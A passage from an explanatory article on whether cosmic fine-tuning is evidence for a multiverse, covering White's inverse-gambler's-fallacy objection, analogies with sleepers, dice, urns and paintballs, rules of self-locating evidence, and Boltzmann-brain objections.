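4. We know that alpha permits life, and this entails that some universe does. Someone who knows a specific fact may not set it aside and reason from a vaguer one.

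White defended the last step with an everyday example. He feels sick, and someone suggests that Adam got drunk last night. That would make it more probable that somebody in the room feels sick, but not that White does, so his nausea is no evidence that Adam got drunk.

### The sleepers and the paintball

John Leslie and P. J. McGrath replied to Hacking in 1988 that we could not have observed a universe without life. In McGrath's analogy, as Goff retells it, Jane sleeps while an unknown number of players each roll a pair of dice once. They wake her only if at least one of them rolls a double six. When she wakes, she is right to infer that there were several players. The probability of waking her is 1 in 36 with one player and about 3 in 4 with fifty, so her waking favours fifty players over one by about 27 to 1.

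White changed one detail, making Jane one of an unknown number of sleepers, each with a partner who rolls a pair of dice once and wakes their own sleeper only on a double six. When Jane wakes, she knows her partner rolled a double six. The probability of that was 1 in 36 however many other sleepers there were, so she learns nothing about their number.

In both stories Jane could not have woken to find that no double six had come up. But any player's double six would have woken McGrath's Jane, while only her partner's would have woken White's. White thinks we are like his Jane, because if another universe had permitted life and ours had not, other people would have existed in our place. McGrath's story would fit us only if we had been something like disembodied spirits searching the multiverse for a habitable universe to enter.

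A bet on a paintball shows how the same two probabilities differ. You stand blindfolded in one square of a field with 10,000 squares, and someone fires a paintball that will land in a random square. You don't know whether you are alone or there is a person in every square. The fair odds against the ball hitting you are 9,999 to 1 either way. The crowd matters only to a bet that the ball will hit somebody, which is certain to win if the field is full. If the ball hits you, you have no new evidence of a crowd, but a stranger who hears only that it hit somebody has evidence favoring a crowd by 10,000 to 1.

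### Unsurprising but unsupported

White held that if we knew on independent grounds that there were many universes, the fine-tuning of ours would give us little reason to suspect a designer. This follows from his account of surprise, because design would no longer make the fine-tuning of our universe much more probable than chance does.

Suppose again that each universe has one chance in a million of permitting life. If there is only one universe, a designer who wants life somewhere must make that one life-permitting, so the evidence favours design over chance by a million to 1. Now suppose there are ten million universes, and the designer makes one of them life-permitting at random and leaves the others to chance. The probability that ours permits life is then 1.1 in a million, compared with 1 in a million without the designer. The evidence now favours design by only 1.1 to 1, although life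 in our universe is as improbable by chance as before. The evidence would still strongly favour a designer who wanted life in every universe, or in ours particularly.

Wilson compares the effect to misleading light. We believe an object is red because it looks red, until we learn that a red lamp is shining on it. Learning about the lamp does not show that the object is some other colour, but it removes our reason for thinking it red. Wilson adds that theories in which the constants vary are much more speculative than mainstream cosmology, so for now we are like someone who knows only that there may be a red lamp.

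With the same numbers, fine-tuning can be evidence against a multiverse. Boyce and Swenson argue in *The Fine-Tuning Argument Against the Multiverse* that if Hacking and White are right, the fine-tuning of our universe tends to favour a single universe. Suppose the prior probability of a designer who wants life somewhere is 1%, whether there is one universe or ten million. The probability that our universe permits life is then about 1% if it is the only one, and about 1 in a million if it is one of ten million. Its fine-tuning therefore favours a single universe by about 10,000 to 1. Someone who gives such a designer a prior of zero does not get this result.

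### Could we have been somewhere else?

White's proof is convincing only if we could not have lived in another universe, or at least should not reason as though we could. Friederich (2018), in *Reconsidering the Inverse Gambler's Fallacy Charge Against the Fine-Tuning Argument*, compares two urn models that give different answers. In Darren Bradley's model, a coin toss decides whether an urn holds one ball or two, and each ball is equally likely to be large or small. A hole in the urn lets out only small balls. If a small ball comes out, two balls are more probable than one by 3 to 2, because at least one small ball is more likely with two. In Klaas Landsman's model, every urn holds one ball and an observer has access to only one urn. A small ball from that urn is no evidence of how many other urns there are. Bradley's balls and Landsman's urns stand for universes, and the observer can reach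 any universe in Bradley's model but only one in Landsman's.

Friederich looked for a closer comparison. Life on Earth depends on the planet's size, its distance from the Sun and its supply of chemical elements. Hardly anyone finds this puzzling, because there are enormous numbers of planets and we had to be on a suitable one. White's objection would still apply to someone who knew of no other planet and inferred from Earth's suitability that there were many, since other planets do not make it more probable that this one is habitable. Nobody has to settle whether that inference is sound, because astronomers have found the other planets. Friederich reaches the same result for our ancestors, who all survived long enough to reproduce. We know from other evidence that they had many siblings who did not.

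He suggests that accepted standards of rationality may not determine whether the inference to many universes is a fallacy. The question would be less urgent if there were independent evidence, such as traces that a collision with another bubble might have left in ours. Theories whose other universes never touch ours can also be tested in principle, but he doubts that such tests will give compelling evidence. The usual method assumes that we are typical observers, which is controversial. It also requires deciding which observers to count, and it is hard to apply if there are infinitely many of them.

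Nick Bostrom noticed another odd consequence of White's proof, which Schell (2014) discusses in *Cosmological Fine-Tuning and the Inverse Gambler's Fallacy*. Someone who learned only that some universe permits life would have strong evidence for many universes. If White is right, learning that this universe is ours must cancel all that evidence, even though we know of nothing that sets ours apart from the rest. This is because White's model guarantees that our universe exists however many there are, while every other possible universe exists only if there are many.

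Cory Juhl and Graham Oppy drop the assumption that our universe was guaranteed to exist. Suppose there are k possible universes, all equally likely to be actual. Ours then exists with probability 1/k if there is one universe and N/k if there are N, so its existence favours N universes over one by N to 1. The ratio would be the same if every setting of the constants permitted life, so this reply defends the inference to many universes but makes fine-tuning irrelevant to it, as Juhl accepts. Schell counts this as a serious fault and looks for a reply in which the degree of fine-tuning matters. Goff objects that there are infinitely many possible universes, so any finite number of actual universes gives ours the same vanishing probability of existing.

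### Goff's argument from eternal inflation

In 2002, Rodney Holder argued that our universe has its constants by definition, so a universe with different constants would not have been ours. On this view, we can ask how probable it was that our universe would exist, but not how probable it was that it would permit life. The more universes there are, the more probable it is that ours would be among them. Neil Manson and Michael Thrush made the weaker point that Hacking and White had assumed without argument that our universe could have had different constants.

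Goff answers by appealing to the multiverse that physicists actually propose. In eternal inflation, a bubble starts as a region of inflating space, and random processes set its constants as inflation there ends. He argues that the region is the same thing before and after, as an embryo is the same individual as the adult it becomes. Our region might therefore have become a universe whose constants rule out life. Its constants also can't be all that defines it, since two bubbles in different places with identical constants would be two universes. The random processes in other regions had no effect on ours, so White's comparison with independent rolls of dice fits the theory well.

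Some people had told Goff that the sleeper stories were unfair because Jane exists before anyone rolls, while we did not exist before our universe did. He therefore imagines a Jane who exists only because a doctor, using dice to decide whether to fertilise the egg she came from, rolled a double six. Jane would be wrong to conclude that many other doctors had rolled dice over other eggs. She could reasonably infer many rolls if her own doctor might have kept rolling over the same egg. That would correspond to our universe getting repeated attempts at its constants, which eternal inflation does not provide.

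A defender could say that a bubble's position and its constants together define it. Goff thinks the only motive for this view is to escape the charge. His argument is strong against Holder's reply, but he assumes that the evidence concerns our universe. Someone who describes the evidence as "I am in a universe that permits life" can accept everything he says about bubbles. Goff touches on this option, arguing that a finite number of universes cannot raise the probability that one particular person exists, because infinitely many people are possible.

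### Evidence about one's own place in the world

Isaacs and colleagues develop that option in detail. They agree with White that we cannot replace the specific evidence with the vaguer fact that life exists somewhere, but they deny that we know how probable the specific evidence is. Suppose each universe has an outside label that nobody inside can see. Roger lives in Universe One, and the chance that Universe One would have life was 1/n. But Roger does not know that his universe is Universe One, so it does not follow that he should have given "my universe has life" a probability of 1/n.

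Philosophers have proposed several rules for this kind of evidence, which they call self-locating. Isaacs and colleagues apply three of them to a model with either one universe or four. Each universe is a room in one of four equally probable colours, and you find yourself in a black one. They calculate how strongly this favours four rooms over one, first if every room is sure to be occupied and then if each has only a one in ten chance of being occupied.

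| Rule | What counts in favour of a hypothesis | Ratio if every room has an occupant | Ratio if one room in ten does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalized Conditionalization | The probability that someone is in your situation | 2.73 | 3.85 |
| Self-Indication | The expected number of people in your situation | 4 | 4 |
| Self-Sampling | The expected share of all people who are in your situation, counting an empty world as zero | 1 | 3.44 |

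When life is rare, all three rules favour four universes. But under Self-Indication the rarity of life makes no difference, so White was right that a multiverse argument based on that rule has nothing to do with fine-tuning.

Each rule also has implausible results elsewhere. If a coin decides whether one person in three sees a red light or two in three do, seeing red should favour the second possibility by 2 to 1. Compartmentalized Conditionalization leaves the odds even, because somebody sees red in either case. Self-Indication favours any hypothesis with more observers, whatever else we know. Self-Sampling can turn a one-in-a-million chance that humanity will soon die out into near certainty, because each of us would make up a larger share of a short-lived species.

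Isaacs and colleagues therefore look for a result that does not depend on choosing a rule. Let p be the probability that a given universe has life. They prove that, under certain assumptions, our evidence favours any number of universes smaller than 1/p over a single one. For example, if p is one in ten, the probability of exactly one inhabited universe is 18% with two universes and 10% with one. Occupants who know that exactly one universe is inhabited cannot tell from the inside whether there is also an empty one, so their evidence still favours two universes.

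The proof assumes that the number of other universes does not affect what any one universe is like, and that our evidence depends only on what happens in our own. Isaacs and colleagues call these assumptions idealised. They mention that a God who insisted on life in at least one universe would violate the first, since a lone universe would then be more likely to have life than one of many. Boyce and Swenson's result depends on the same kind of possibility.

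Boyce replies in *Fine Tuning Indexical Evidence* that the calculation treats two pieces of evidence as one: the existence of our universe and its fine-tuning. In his model, two fair coin tosses decide whether each of two rooms exists. Every room that exists has one sleeper, who wakes only if a roll of two dice gives a double six. Given only these rules, the probability of two rooms is 1 in 4. When Jane, a sleeper who has woken, takes into account that her room exists, the probability rises to 1 in 2, because the other room still depends on a coin toss. The double six that woke her does not change the probability further. Boyce concludes that the existence of this universe may support a multiverse, but that this is a different argument from the one about fine-tuning.

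His result is less clear-cut under the other rules. With Self-Sampling, the probability of two rooms is 1 in 3 if every sleeper is certain to wake, and 0.4965 if waking takes a double six. Fine-tuning raises the probability of many rooms here, but only by cancelling a penalty that the rule imposes on hypotheses with more people. It never raises the probability above the 1 in 2 that Jane had from knowing that her room exists. Whether this counts as evidence for many rooms depends on which background knowledge the comparison starts from. Ruyant (2024), in *Indexicality, Bayesian background and self-location in fine-tuning arguments for the multiverse*, also treats the choice of background as crucial, but concludes that the objection about "this universe" is not a good reason to resist a multiverse.

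Boyce (2025), in *Fine-Tuning is Not Evidence for a Multiverse*, applies his distinction to analogies like McGrath's. In such cases, he argues, the observer learns something from the fact that the trial took place, and the improbability of its outcome does not matter. Isaacs and colleagues disagree, holding that the improbability does matter on two of their three rules.

### Boltzmann brains

William Lane Craig raises an objection that does not depend on the inverse gambler's fallacy. Given enough time, particles moving at random will occasionally form a working brain with false memories before falling apart again. Physicists call these Boltzmann brains, after the nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. A fluctuation is far more likely to make one brain than an orderly universe full of people. Craig argues that if we were random members of a multiverse, we should therefore expect to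 be Boltzmann brains, or at least to see a much smaller patch of order. We see a vast orderly universe, so he takes our experience as strong evidence against the multiverse.

The objection works against a multiverse in which ordinary observers also arise by random fluctuation. In eternal inflation, ordinary observers arise instead after bubbles form, cool and produce stars. Whether Boltzmann brains outnumber people then depends on how often each process happens, and a theory may predict either result. A single universe would also eventually produce more Boltzmann brains than it ever had people, if it lasted long enough with particles still moving at random.

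Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, argue that we should reject theories in which Boltzmann brains predominate. They hold that an observer should make predictions as if she had been picked at random from all the observers in a theory who share her present beliefs about herself and her surroundings. Suppose that on one theory 999 in every 1,000 such observers are Boltzmann brains that will dissolve within a second, and on a rival theory none are. If the next second passes normally, the evidence favours the rival by 1,000 to 1. A Boltzmann brain might falsely remember passing this test, so the test helps only someone who trusts their memory. But anyone who distrusts their memory that much also loses the astronomical evidence that made the theory of many universes credible.

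Azhar and colleagues also say that without an assumption of typicality like this, observations could hardly rule out any theory of a very large universe. Their method weights each possible universe by the number of observers in the relevant state, as Self-Indication does, so it raises the probability of a large universe whether or not life is rare.

Craig's objection and White's rest on opposite assumptions. Craig treats us as a random sample of all observers, while White holds that we could have existed only in this universe. If White is right, Boltzmann brains in other universes have no bearing on what we should expect to see. A critic can still combine the objections into a dilemma. If we may reason as if we could have been anywhere, we should expect to be Boltzmann brains, and if we may not, fine-tuning is no evidence for other universes. A supporter of the multiverse can accept the first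 option by offering a theory in which ordinary observers outnumber the brains. But in eternal inflation there may be infinitely many of both, and physicists have not agreed on how to compare them. Azhar and colleagues set aside this difficulty, called the measure problem, and expect their method to extend to infinite universes once somebody solves it.
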